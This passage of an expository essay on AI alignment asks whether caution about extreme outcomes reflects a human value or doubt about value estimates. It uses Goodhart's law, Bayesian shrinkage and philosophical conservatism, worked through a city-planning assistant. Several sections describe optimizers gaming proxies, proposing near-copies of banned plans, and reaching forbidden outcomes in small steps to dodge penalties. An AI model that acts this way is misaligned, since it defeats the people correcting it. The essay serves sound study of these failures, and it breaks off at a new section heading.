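# Caution about extreme outcomes: a human value or epistemic humility?

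## Two explanations for one dislike

People tend to dislike the prospect of a future that looks nothing like the life they know, even when it seems to offer more of what they say they want. Designers of an AI system that acts on human preferences have to decide how it should interpret this dislike. People may value familiarity for its own sake, as they value friendship or comfort, in which case a strange future is worse for them simply because it is strange. Or human and machine judgement may both be unreliable that far from experience, in which case a favourable forecast of a strange future deserves little trust. Both explanations support caution today, but they have different implications once people learn more about the strange future or come to approve of it.

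An *extreme outcome* here is a state of the world, good or bad, that is far outside what people have experienced or judged. A world without disease and a world without people would both count as extreme.

Suppose a city uses an AI assistant to draft long-range plans. The assistant has learned from residents' ratings of ordinary measures, such as bus routes, school hours and rents, to predict how good a plan would be for them. It finds a plan that scores three times as high as the best ordinary one. Under this plan, nobody would work, households would dissolve, and residents would spend most of their waking lives in simulations tailored to each of them. The residents read the plan and reject it.

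The assistant could strike that one plan off the list, but it would probably then propose a near copy in which residents spend slightly less time in the simulation. Stuart Armstrong described this failure in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). After a patch of the form "avoid X", an agent does almost exactly what it was going to do anyway and narrowly misses X. Armstrong suggested instead having the agent treat the instruction as information about what people want it to avoid, which helps only if the agent knows what the information is about.

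The same puzzle comes up with much smaller choices. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice looks the same whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, eating them is a *terminal* goal, something she wants for its own sake, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, the goal is *instrumental*, and the assistant would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

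### Utility, proxies and beliefs about values

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Nobody can write down one that captures everything people want, so designers have the agent optimize a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target when an agent optimizes it hard. Armstrong's example, in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), is a nail factory that counts straight pieces of metal as a stand-in for nails. An agent that gained control of the world's metal production would keep raising the count while the output of real nails collapsed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments over a wide range of environments and reward functions, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point often made performance on the true objective worse.

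Hard optimization and extreme outcomes tend to occur together. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a reason in a remark that Armstrong quotes in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). When an objective mentions only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may turn out to care about one of those. The city's ratings covered buses and rents but not whether residents would still live with their families.

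Designers can give the agent several *value hypotheses* instead of a single proxy. Each hypothesis is a candidate for what people value, and the agent assigns it a probability. The agent's probabilities before it sees a piece of evidence are its *prior*, and those afterwards are its *posterior*. Say the assistant starts at 50% on "residents value quiet" and 50% on "residents don't care about noise". If a complaint about noise is three times as likely under the "quiet" hypothesis, one complaint moves that hypothesis to 75%. To choose between options, the agent computes the *expected utility* of each option *a*, which is the average of its utility under each value hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis.

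EU(*a*) = p₁U₁(*a*) + p₂U₂(*a*) + … + pₙUₙ(*a*)

This procedure alone does not make an agent cautious. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot that assigns a 50.1% probability to people wanting it on the left square and 49.9% to their wanting it on the right. It earns one point for each turn on the correct square, so staying left earns an expected 0.501 points a turn and staying right earns 0.499. The robot therefore goes left and stays there forever, and the nearly even chance that it is wrong does not affect its behaviour. When the robot can learn nothing more, as here, any caution has to come from the content of the hypotheses.

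### The exchange between Armstrong and Demski

Armstrong argued in 2019 that designers cause Goodhart failures by not telling the agent what they know about their proxy. They know that it is too simple, roughly in what way, and that they tend to be overconfident about it. If the agent's beliefs include all of this, Armstrong wrote, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all."

The supporting example is a robot that must cross a floor to reach a flag. It loses a point for every turn it takes and 100 points for running over a baby. Under these rules alone, it avoids the baby but smashes the vases. Armstrong proposes that it treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. From labelled cases, it learns that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby, so running over a valued object loses 10 points. When it doesn't know which objects are valued,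 its best route takes nine turns and runs over two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

Armstrong then adds the complication that people underestimate how many objects they will turn out to value. After each round of breakage they raise their guess, from one in twelve to one in nine to one in six, where it stays, although in hindsight they value one in three. A robot that has seen these guesses fall short can use one in three instead, and it then risks crushing only one object.

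The robot has learned two different kinds of fact. One is about values (people value one object in six), and the other is about how far to trust an estimate (people guess too low). Armstrong puts both into the same set of beliefs, and each makes the robot swerve, so there is no need to distinguish them in order to save vases.

*All I know is Goodhart* reduces the idea to a single piece of knowledge. Write U for the true utility, V for the proxy, and W for the gap between them, so that U = V + W. If the agent considers every possible gap exactly as likely as its opposite, the gaps cancel out and it maximizes V as though there were no gap at all. Now add the one thing the designers are sure of, which is that pushing V to its maximum works out worse, in true utility, than some unambitious default policy. In expected values:

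U(default) > U(maximize V)

Replace U with V + W and rearrange:

W(default) − W(maximize V) > V(maximize V) − V(default) ≥ 0

So the gap must be worse under all-out optimization than under the default, and by more than the proxy's apparent gain. The possible gaps no longer cancel, and the agent stops maximizing V blindly. One commenter doubted that this would achieve much, since the agent could look for another policy with a very high V that the inequality doesn't cover. That seems right as far as it goes, since the inequality is only one fact about one policy. But the algebra is the same whether W is something people value that the proxy left out or an error in the proxy's number.

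Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a more basic doubt. If a somewhat wrong utility function is unsafe to optimize hard, asked Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), why should a weighted average of many such functions be any safer? The average is one more somewhat wrong function. It might stand up to more pressure before it breaks, but that is a difference of degree. (Demski's detailed objections concern whether the agent's probabilities are accurate and whether the truth is among its hypotheses at all.)

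Armstrong replied in the comments that the agent needs facts about the shape of human values, for instance that losing one key ingredient can be very bad. His earlier essay, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), works through such a case. In its example, people care about five known variables and about 100 out of another 1,000, but the agent cannot tell which 100. It has 1,000 units to invest, with diminishing returns on each variable. When its goal is the average of the five known variables, it puts 200 units into each and ignores everything else. When its goal is the lowest value among all 105 variables that matter, it spreads the units over nearly all 1,005. The agent maximizes expected utility in both versions, and only its information about values differs. By the end of their exchange, Armstrong and Demski agreed that such information weakens Goodhart's law, but they had not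 settled whether it can ever remove the problem entirely.

In a separate thread under Armstrong's essay, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked whether the agent's uncertainty about values would ever end. Armstrong answered that it would never fully end, because some of it is fuzziness in human concepts, which would remain even if the agent knew everything about the universe and human brains. Wei Dai objected that an agent that hedges forever could waste astronomical resources on things people might have valued but don't. How much that objection matters depends on why the agent is cautious.

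A designer might naturally put "people dislike extremes" into such an agent's prior. The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme, holds that a good prior has to contain whatever the designers know about where the link between the proxy and true value might break, though the group admits to being confused about what makes such a prior correct. Its extreme example is the rule "don't kill people", which most people would call a value but the group treats as knowledge about where the proxy may fail. A dislike of extremes can also be classed as either.

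### The value account and the humility account

The *value account* is the view that people's dislike of extreme outcomes is one of the things they value for its own sake. For an agent, this means that the value hypotheses with most of the probability include a loss that grows as an outcome *x* moves away from what people have experienced or judged:

U(*x*) = G(*x*) − D(*x*)

D(*x*) is the loss from unfamiliarity, and G(*x*) covers everything else people care about. A perfect forecast of life under *x* would not change D(*x*), just as an excellent survey of a new house doesn't help someone who wants to stay in the old one.

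The *humility account* is the view that the dislike signals that estimates of value are unreliable for extreme outcomes. On this account the utility function has no D(*x*) in it. The agent has a *noisy score*, one imperfect measurement of how good an option is:

s(*x*) = U(*x*) + e(*x*)

The error e(*x*) tends to be larger the further *x* is from experience, and people's dislike of extreme outcomes is a warning about that error. Avoiding extreme outcomes is then an instrumental goal, a way to avoid bad mistakes, while on the value account it is a terminal goal.

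*Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) describes a robotics experiment that shows the second kind of caution without any dislike of the outcome. One robot has to leave an object where another can collect it. The learned value estimate is far too high for a central drop-off area from which pick-up is impossible, because the collecting robot never trained on objects left there. A version of the system that doesn't measure uncertainty acts on the estimate and drops the object in the central area. The version that does measure it chooses the next-best spot where uncertainty is low. Suitable training data from the central area would make this caution unnecessary.

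Both accounts could be partly true of the same people, and an agent could divide its probability between them, but their predictions differ. As reliable evidence about an extreme outcome accumulates, caution should fade on the humility account and stay at full strength on the value account. The accounts also differ on how an agent should respond to people's *endorsement* of a drastic change, meaning their approval before or after they have lived with it. An agent built on the humility account should treat the approval as further evidence that the change is good and become less cautious, while an agent built on the value account should keep counting the unfamiliarity against the change for as long as it believes people hold that value.

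### The running example

The city is choosing between two plans, each with a noisy utility score. Option F, the best familiar plan, scores 10, and Option X, the extreme plan, scores 30. An assistant that takes the scores at face value picks X, but the residents want F.

If the value account is right, the assistant should look for the missing 20 units in D(X), the loss residents would feel even if the plan delivered everything else it promised. If the humility account is right, it should look in e(X), because the plan may never have been worth anything near 30. The assistant can't determine either quantity from the residents' refusal alone. It still has to find out how much the unfamiliarity would bother them, or how far off a score of 30 tends to be for plans of this kind and what such plans are usually worth.

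## Caution as something people value

On the value account, the assistant has to subtract from each score what the unfamiliarity would cost the residents. Say that this is 2 units for Option F and 25 for Option X:

U(F) = 10 − 2 = 8

U(X) = 30 − 25 = 5

It chooses F. It would still choose X if the plan's other benefits were large enough. With a score of 34 instead of 30, X would end up at 9 and win. If X were simply banned, it would have a reason to propose a near copy of X, but here it has little reason to do so. A version with slightly less time in the simulations might score 29 and lose 24, which again leaves 5.

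It is harder to know what the 25 measures. Residents might dislike how far X is from the life they know, or that it gives them a lot of one good and little of the others. They might want to keep their particular jobs and households, or they might object to ending up in a world where nobody can say what they want. Each objection gives a different utility function, so an assistant that picks the wrong one can still misjudge the next plan even if it judged F and X correctly.

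### Distance and imbalance

The most direct version is a penalty on distance from the familiar:

U(*x*) = G(*x*) − k·d(*x*, b)

Here b is the *baseline*, the state of the world that people are used to. d(*x*, b) is the distance from b to *x*, and k is how much people mind each unit of distance. In the example, k is 1 and the distances are 2 and 25.

The shape of the penalty affects how far the agent moves. Suppose that everything else people care about improves by g for each unit of distance. The formula above then gives a net gain of g − k per unit, so the agent either stays where it is or goes as far as it can. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the distance, the net gain is g·d − k·d², which is highest at d = g/(2k), so the agent moves a moderate distance and stops. The squared penalty is probably closer to how most people feel about change, since they tolerate small changes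 easily.

A penalty for moving far from the baseline applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so a world without disease would be penalized too. Charlie Steiner, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, makes a similar complaint about AI designs that avoid large side effects. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay of the sequence *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner notes that such designs become a drawback if people want to "make renovations to the galaxy".

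Two other formulas look cautious without mentioning distance at all. One gives each good diminishing returns, for instance by taking square roots:

U(*x*) = √g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ

Here g₁ is the amount of the first good, and so on. The first unit of a good adds 1 to the total and the hundred-and-first adds about 0.05, so the agent spreads its efforts. The other formula is a *smooth minimum*, which depends mostly on whichever good is in shortest supply:

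U(*x*) = −(1/β)·ln[(e^(−βg₁) + … + e^(−βgₙ))/n]

This is close to the lowest of the n amounts when β is large, and close to their average when β is near zero.

Armstrong came to the smooth minimum by thinking about what happens when some human concern gets no weight. One example is an AI that maximizes a mix of how far people's preferences are satisfied and how much pleasure they feel, with weight q on preferences and 1 − q on pleasure. Values of q between 5% and 95% lead to very different futures, all of which Armstrong considers acceptable. At q = 0, people are happy but their preferences count for nothing, while at q = 1 they might get everything they ask for and be permanently miserable. A critic asked why 5% should be far enough from zero. If moving from 100% to 5% halved the satisfaction of preferences, and preferences turned out to be what mattered, the loss would be as bad as a 50%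 chance of losing the whole future. Armstrong admitted that the argument was vague. The important thing, in Armstrong's view, is that every preference has some real influence, and a smooth minimum might ensure that better than fixed weights do.

In this argument, "extreme" refers to the weights, and the futures Armstrong accepts can differ from present life to any degree. For example, suppose people care about two goods, comfort and companionship, and the agent has three plans. The modest plan improves both a little. The lonely plan makes everyone rich but leaves them alone. The radical plan gives people long lives in new bodies, with plenty of both goods, in settlements unlike any that exist. The table sets k at 3 and β at 1.

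| Plan | Comfort | Companionship | Distance | Plain total | Total minus distance penalty | Sum of square roots | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 17 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Lonely | 30 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Radical | 30 | 30 | 18 | 60 | 6 | 11.0 | 30 |

All three cautious formulas rank the modest plan above the lonely one, although the plain total doesn't. The distance penalty ranks the radical plan last, but the square roots and the smooth minimum rank it first by a wide margin because they penalize only lopsided outcomes. An agent built on either of those two would not oppose an extreme outcome that was good in every respect.

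The assistant can't work out which formula to use from the residents' refusal of Option X, because X is both strange and lopsided. It would learn much more from their opinion of something like the radical plan.

### Attachment to what already exists

Some residents might refuse X because it would dissolve the households they have now, however good the substitutes. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this attitude, which he describes as a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He gives three grounds for it: people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, they can value it because of its relation to them, and they have to accept some things as given. According to the *Editor's Preface* to the book that reprints the essay, Cohen wrote it in response to a proposal that his Oxford college, All Souls,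 take outside funding, and despite its title he remained firmly opposed to the British Conservative Party.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book of that name, puts the bias into a formula. Write v(*x*) for the value of an existing thing and Δ(*x*) for the extra weight it gets because it exists. Then *y* should replace *x* only if

v(*y*) − v(*x*) > Δ(*x*)

For whole outcomes, this amounts to subtracting the Δ of every valuable thing that the outcome destroys. The penalty depends on what the outcome destroys, not on how novel it is. The radical plan incurs no penalty if its builders leave the old towns standing for anyone who wants to stay, but pulling down one ordinary library to build another does incur one.

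Cohen's main argument has three premises. Anything valuable in itself deserves to be cherished. Nobody cherishes a thing if they see no reason to regret its destruction. And people who care only about how much value the world contains have no reason to regret losing a good thing when a better one replaces it. Cohen concludes that caring only about amounts of value is the wrong attitude to valuable things, and that some bias towards existing ones is right.

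In the test case, a sculptor could melt down a fine statue worth 100 units of value to make a slightly better one worth 101. An agent that counts only value would melt the old statue. Cohen objects that this treats the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". If Δ is 20, a conservative agent keeps the old statue unless the new one would be worth more than 120. Cohen admits that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", since it can mean giving up as much as 20 units of value to keep one statue.

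Many people will agree that the sculptor should leave the statue alone when the gain is only one unit, but they may not need Cohen's principle to say so. Reuben Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a thing's history can add to its value, so the old statue may have been worth more than 100 all along. Sass tries to rule this out with an example in which a new office block is better than a historic building, all things considered, by 0.1 units, or 0.01, or 0.001. Keeping the old building still seems right. But a defender of maximizing value can reply that anyone with this intuition is still implicitly counting the old building as more valuable, whatever the example stipulates. The dispute makes little practical difference for an AI system, because it should subtract the loss under either description.

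In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Jacob Nebel (2021) finds a gap in the argument. Caring about a thing, and not just its value, doesn't obviously rule out exchanging it. Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and lose it while getting another that was also hers and matters to you in the same way. It isn't clear that you have much to regret, even though you never treated the first dress as a mere means.

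Nebel also thinks the principle covers the wrong things. It implies that people have reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. And if a counterfeit had replaced Aristotle's lost second book of the *Poetics*, the principle would give people a reason to keep the counterfeit but none to recover the original. Nebel's own version protects things worth caring about for their own sake, when being preserved is good for them. That includes people, and perhaps artworks and ecosystems, but not sensations.

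In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Travis Quigley (2024) bases the bias on psychology instead. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, including some of no special value, and losing them hurts. Because attachment outlasts its object and fades slowly, this version explains why people want lost things restored. An AI system could probably use Quigley's version most easily, since it can look for evidence of attachment in what people say and do, while finding out what is good for a statue would be much harder.

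### Whether the attachment is a mistake

An assistant might accept that residents are attached to the present but still see that attachment as an error to correct on their behalf. Many economists and philosophers take that view of *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. In 1985, the Coca-Cola Company replaced its formula with one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers rejected the new drink, mostly because the company had withdrawn the old one.

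Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this case to introduce an argument that the bias is sometimes fully rational. Part of the argument answers objections to the bias, on the assumption that preferences are rational as long as they are informed and free of arbitrary distinctions. Better information would not always remove the bias, because experimenters have found it where people had no relevant fact left to learn. The charge of arbitrariness seems harder to answer. If a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents and no costs, the fact that people now drive on the left would seem a poor reason to refuse. Nebel argues that refusing looks arbitrary because nothing about left-hand traffic is worth keeping for its own sake. Someone who holds that all reasons come from people's own preferences can't give that explanation.

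The positive part of the argument starts from Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things. Nebel adds that if people have reason to preserve something, they also have reason to prefer outcomes in which they preserve it. So they have some reason to prefer the status quo when it preserves such things. In the Book of Job, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job has reason to wish that the first children had lived, however fine the later ones are.

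Nebel offers no new argument for Cohen's principle, so this part is no stronger than the principle. The reason the principle provides can also be outweighed, and it does not count in favour of preserving injustice. Nebel warns that people may use this reason to rationalize preferences they hold for worse reasons.

Cohen and Nebel both defend reasons that are meant to hold regardless of what people want. The value account requires only that people care about keeping what they have, and that there is some ground for thinking this isn't simply a mistake. Cohen's and Nebel's arguments provide that ground for children, statues and colleges. They give much less support to the distance penalty, because Nebel grants that being the status quo may not in itself be a reason to prefer something. This literature therefore supports a resident who says "I'd lose my family" far more than one who says "it's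 just too strange."

### Where models of people disagree

Steiner arrives at caution by doubting that people have a single set of true values. People are physical systems, and saying what a person wants means choosing a model of that person. In Steiner's example, two observers can disagree about whether a reluctant addict wants heroin while agreeing on all the data. If observation can't determine which model is correct, Steiner argues, an AI should model people the way they want to be modelled, which it has to learn from them, though Steiner accepts that this is circular.

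A preference about how one's own preferences are interpreted, changed or acted on is a *meta-preference*. People could have a meta-preference against ending up where reasonable models of them give conflicting answers. One way to write the idea down is

U(*x*) = average of U₁(*x*), …, Uₙ(*x*) − λ·(highest − lowest)

where each Uᵢ is an acceptable model of what people value and λ is how much they mind disagreement. Suppose three models score Option F at 8, 10 and 12, and Option X at 5, 30 and 55. The averages are 10 and 30, as before. With λ = 0.5, the penalties are 2 and 25, and F again wins by 8 to 5. A very strange plan would cost nothing if all the models agreed about it, and a familiar problem like the addict's would cost something.

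This formula looks much like an allowance for error. It belongs to the value account only because, on Steiner's view, the disagreement doesn't come from ignorance, since someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could still infer different wants from it. In a comment under *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner wrote that not wanting to go to the extremes that one can get from a model of oneself "is itself a meta-preference". An AI that is good at learning meta-preferences should therefore learn this one, or at least find it consistent with the meta-preferences it started with.

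Steiner also denies that such caution gives up anything wonderful, writing that there is "no indescribable heavenworld" in the strange states where the models disagree. The notion of human preferences breaks down in those states, which Steiner considers bad.

The denial follows if there are no true values, because a strange world then has nothing to satisfy beyond what the models describe. Someone who thinks there are facts about what is good for people, and that current models capture them badly, has no reason to accept it. Models built from present behaviour might also disagree about a world whose inhabitants know exactly what they want. Steiner's own position isn't purely about values, either. Steiner explains in the same comment that they wouldn't trust their own evaluations of weird situations, especially situations someone had chosen to produce weird evaluations, which is very close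 to the humility account.

The commenter who had prompted these remarks replied that "sometimes every option is out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the data the AI has learned from. The future differs from the past, particularly if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. A penalty can still rank such options, but only if it keeps growing as they get stranger. If the world changes so much that the penalties on F and X both rise by 20, to 22 and 45, the totals are −12 and −15, and F still ranks higher. But if people can't tell very strange from extremely strange, so that the penalty never exceeds 20, F totals −10 and X totals 10, and the assistant picks X, the more extreme plan.

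### Familiar to whom, and when

A distance penalty needs a baseline, and people don't share one. They may not even agree on which features count. As Nebel notes, different outcomes can count as the status quo under different criteria. A Coca-Cola drinker, for example, may care more about keeping the brand than the taste. A plan that kept every street but abolished marriage would count as a small change if only physical layout were measured. Steiner has a related worry about methods for limiting side effects. People can easily read and adjust a method's settings, but no setting turns it into a completely different method, and people may object to the method itself.

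The running example is very sensitive to whose baseline the assistant uses. Suppose that a share p of the residents already spend most of their time in virtual worlds. For them the penalties are reversed, 25 on F and 2 on X. Averaged over the whole city, the totals are

U(F) = 8 − 23p

U(X) = 5 + 23p

These are equal when p is 3/46, or about 6.5%. If one resident in fifteen is already at home in the simulations, the assistant moves everybody into them. A designer could give extra weight to the people who would lose most, but that is a decision about fairness, which can't be derived from a measure of distance.

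Change over time causes as much trouble. With a fixed baseline, say the year the assistant was switched on, later generations will live under a penalty based on what was familiar to their great-grandparents. A baseline that moves with people's experience avoids this, but lets an agent reach a distant outcome in small steps. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, and a single leap of 25 units has a penalty of 25, then a step of one unit has a penalty of 0.04. If the baseline catches up after every step, the assistant can take the residents all the way to X in 25 steps for a total penalty of 1. A penalty proportional to distance doesn't have this weakness, since the 25 steps would add up to 25, but it makes the agent either stay put or go as far as it can.

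Attachment to existing things has its own version of the problem, because a replacement also exists once someone has made it. Bader asks why the replacement's bonus shouldn't count too. If it does, the two bonuses may cancel and the bias disappears. If the bonus counts only once the replacement exists, the agent's verdicts depend on what already exists. Suppose an old library is worth 10, two possible replacements are worth 12 and 16, and each building gets a bonus of 5 once it exists. The city should build the library worth 16, since the gain of 6 exceeds the bonus, but not the one worth 12. If it builds the one worth 12 by mistake, though, it should now keep it, because the remaining gain is only 4. Nebel points out, in discussing such reversals, that the two preferences don't contradict each other, because people hold them from different starting points. Still, an agent could make a mistake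 and then have a reason to keep the result.

Bader adds a worse case, in which the bias also applies to bad things. If existing good things deserve extra positive weight, perhaps existing bad things deserve extra negative weight. Suppose that a prison worth −10 counts as −13 because it exists. Replacing it with a prison worth −12 then looks like an improvement. Once the new prison exists, it counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. The prisons get steadily worse even though each replacement looks like an improvement. Cohen could avoid this problem by restricting the bias to good things, but Bader asks what would justify the restriction.

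Quigley's idea that attachment fades suggests a compromise in which the baseline slowly follows people's experience. That would stop an agent from rushing the residents into X one small step after another. A patient agent could still get them there by waiting after each step until they no longer missed what they had lost.

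## Caution as doubt about value estimates

On the humility account, the strangeness of Option X doesn't in itself harm the residents, and the assistant should avoid X only because it doesn't know what X is worth. But uncertainty alone doesn't make an expected-utility maximizer cautious. Suppose X, with its score of 30, is equally likely to be worth 60 or nothing. The average is still 30, so the assistant still prefers X to F. Doubt changes its choice only if it lowers that average or gives the assistant a reason to wait.

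Armstrong's robot, which is 50.1% sure that people want it on the left square, goes there and never leaves. Armstrong argues that this isn't a mistake. Before knowing which hypothesis will turn out more probable, even someone who wants the robot on the right would tell it to follow the likelier one, because alternating wastes turns crossing between the squares. They would object only after learning the probabilities.

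Small changes to the example alter the robot's behaviour, even though its uncertainty stays the same. If a new square earns 0.7 a turn under the left hypothesis and 0.5 under the right one, its expected score is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60 a turn, and the robot accepts the compromise. If the new square instead earns 1.5 under the left hypothesis and −0.1 under the right one, the expected score is about 0.70, and the robot goes there even though it would lose points if the right hypothesis were true. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot keeps returning to both squares for as long as it runs. Armstrong concludes that people fear hard optimization because they already know something about their values, such as that twice as much friendship doesn't make up for a world with no fun.

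### Shrinkage

Doubt can lower the estimated value of X because a high score is often partly luck. If three plans are all worth exactly zero, and each gets a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest score averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the top plan should expect to be disappointed by that much. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed adjusting the scores by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the others, which Smith and Winkler reaffirmed in a 2007 correction after finding an error in their original simulation.

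The adjustment for a single score takes a few lines to derive. Before it sees the score, the assistant believes that the plan's true utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The score s is the true utility plus a normal error with mean zero and variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible utility u by the probability of seeing s if u were correct. The product is proportional to

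exp[−(u − μ)²/(2τ²) − (s − u)²/(2σ²)]

This is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where the slope of the exponent is zero, which gives

(u − μ)/τ² = (s − u)/σ²

Solving for u gives the formula for *shrinkage*, which pulls a noisy score back toward the prior average, and further the noisier it is:

posterior mean = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)] × (score − prior mean)

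Suppose the assistant's prior for each plan has mean 0 and variance 100. Residents have rated measures like option F many times, so F's noise variance is only 25 (a typical error of 5). Nobody has rated anything like X, so its noise variance is 900 (a typical error of 30).

F: 0 + [100/(100 + 25)] × (10 − 0) = 8

X: 0 + [100/(100 + 900)] × (30 − 0) = 3

The assistant chooses F by 8 to 3. On the value account it chose F by 8 to 5, so this one decision wouldn't show an observer which account the designers had used. The two would respond very differently to a better score, though. On the value account X wins with any score above 33, while here it needs more than 80. The deduction also grows with the score, from 27 units at a score of 30 to 54 at a score of 60. (Further scores for X would reduce the noise, and the deduction with it.)

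Shrinkage changes the choice here only because the two plans have different amounts of noise. If all plans had the same prior and the same noise, the assistant would multiply every score by the same fraction, which would leave their order unchanged. Demski made a similar point in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, arguing that a correction that only rescales the final scores can't change a decision. Such a correction can still matter at an earlier step, for instance when an AI decides how much to give up to keep access to a class of options that it tends to overrate.

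The result also depends on how good the assistant expects extreme plans to be. If the prior mean for plans like X is m, then X is worth 3 + 0.9m, which beats F once m is above about 5.6. With a prior mean of 40, shrinkage would raise X from 30 to 39. Shrinkage therefore produces caution only if the assistant already expects little from extreme plans, and being uncertain is not a reason to expect that.

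Statisticians often estimate the prior from the whole group of options, as in hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both use this method. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to A/B tests, the randomized trials that companies use to compare versions of a product. A company that has run thousands of these tests has a good idea of what the next one is likely to show, but no city has a record of past attempts to dissolve its households.

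### When the size of the error is unknown

In practice, the assistant wouldn't know the noise variance either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 25 or 900 for a given plan. If it is 25, scores rarely exceed about 22, so a very high score is evidence that the variance is 900. In the table, the prior mean is still 0 and the prior variance is still 100.

| Score | Chance that the noise is low | Estimated worth |
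|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 41% | 7.8 |
| 30 | 11% | 5.3 |
| 40 | 1% | 4.3 |

A plan that scores 20 is now a better choice than one that scores 30 or 40. If the assistant knew the noise variance, a higher score would always raise its estimate of a plan's value. Because it doesn't, an implausibly high score is evidence that the scoring method is unreliable. The residents reacted to X in roughly this way.

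Above 40, the estimated worth slowly climbs again, because the noise in this example can't be worse than 900. The AI Safety Camp group removed that limit in the simulations in its *AISC team report*. For each possible action, the group drew a standard deviation from an exponential distribution with an average of 0.3, then drew an error with that standard deviation. The true values came from a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 in one simulation and from a standard normal distribution in the other. In both, expected true value was greatest at moderate scores and fell back toward the prior average of zero as scores became very high, so the actions with the highest scores were not the best choice.

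The problem can also occur below the highest scores. In another of the group's examples, the errors clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased. The group calls this "Goodhart's rollercoaster".

### A small chance of a near-total loss

Doubt can also lower the average if some plausible value hypothesis counts the extreme outcome as a disaster. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) compares this to speeding round a blind corner. The driver probably won't hit anyone, but hitting someone would be so bad that the driver should slow down anyway.

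Suppose the assistant assigns 90% probability to value hypotheses under which X is worth 30. It assigns the other 10% to a hypothesis under which time with simulated people is no substitute for real relationships and X is worth −250.

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−250) = 2

If F is worth 10 either way, the assistant would choose F by a wide margin. It would switch to X if the probability of the bad hypothesis fell below about 7%, whereas a worst-case rule would reject X as long as that hypothesis remained plausible. This caution fits the humility account because none of the hypotheses includes a dislike of the unfamiliar. If the assistant became sure that simulated company was good enough, it would have no reason left for caution.

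The argument works only if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. If another 10% goes to a hypothesis on which X is worth 310, leaving 80% on 30, the average returns to 30. Armstrong argues that we should expect larger losses because two small changes to the world may cancel out, but the same changes made a million times larger will typically leave things much worse. This is persuasive for plans that push a few variables very far, but less so for a plan like the radical one in the earlier table, which provides plenty of every good.

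Designers would also have to check whether the familiar plan is a disaster under any of the hypotheses. If the assistant assigned a 10% probability to the view that another century of disease and ageing is a catastrophe, F would also receive a large deduction.

### Waiting

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Armstrong's essay that the robot with two squares can never find out what people want. He added that an agent that can learn will almost always do worse by optimizing its current best guess. Armstrong agreed.

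Learning can justify caution even when the extreme plan is better on average. Suppose X is equally likely to be worth 50 or −20, for an average of 15, while F is worth 8. An assistant that has to choose today picks X. But suppose that adopting X is irreversible, and that another year under F would cost 2 units and reveal what X is worth. The residents could then adopt X if it is worth 50 and keep F if it isn't:

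0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 27

Waiting scores higher than adopting X now, 27 to 15. If residents could leave X as easily as they entered it, they might as well try it and see.

One commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* extended this argument to the life of the universe. People may need a long time to work out their values, but that time will be very short by comparison, so an AI should keep open all the futures they might choose. Another commenter wanted the AI to ask its overseers whenever its hypotheses imply different judgments of a plan. Demski replied that the value of information is limited. An AI shouldn't use a galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of human preferences, so at some point it will stop investigating, with several hypotheses still plausible, and optimize their average as hard as it can. In the example, the assistant should stop waiting once the loss from waiting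 reaches 14 units.

### When abstaining helps

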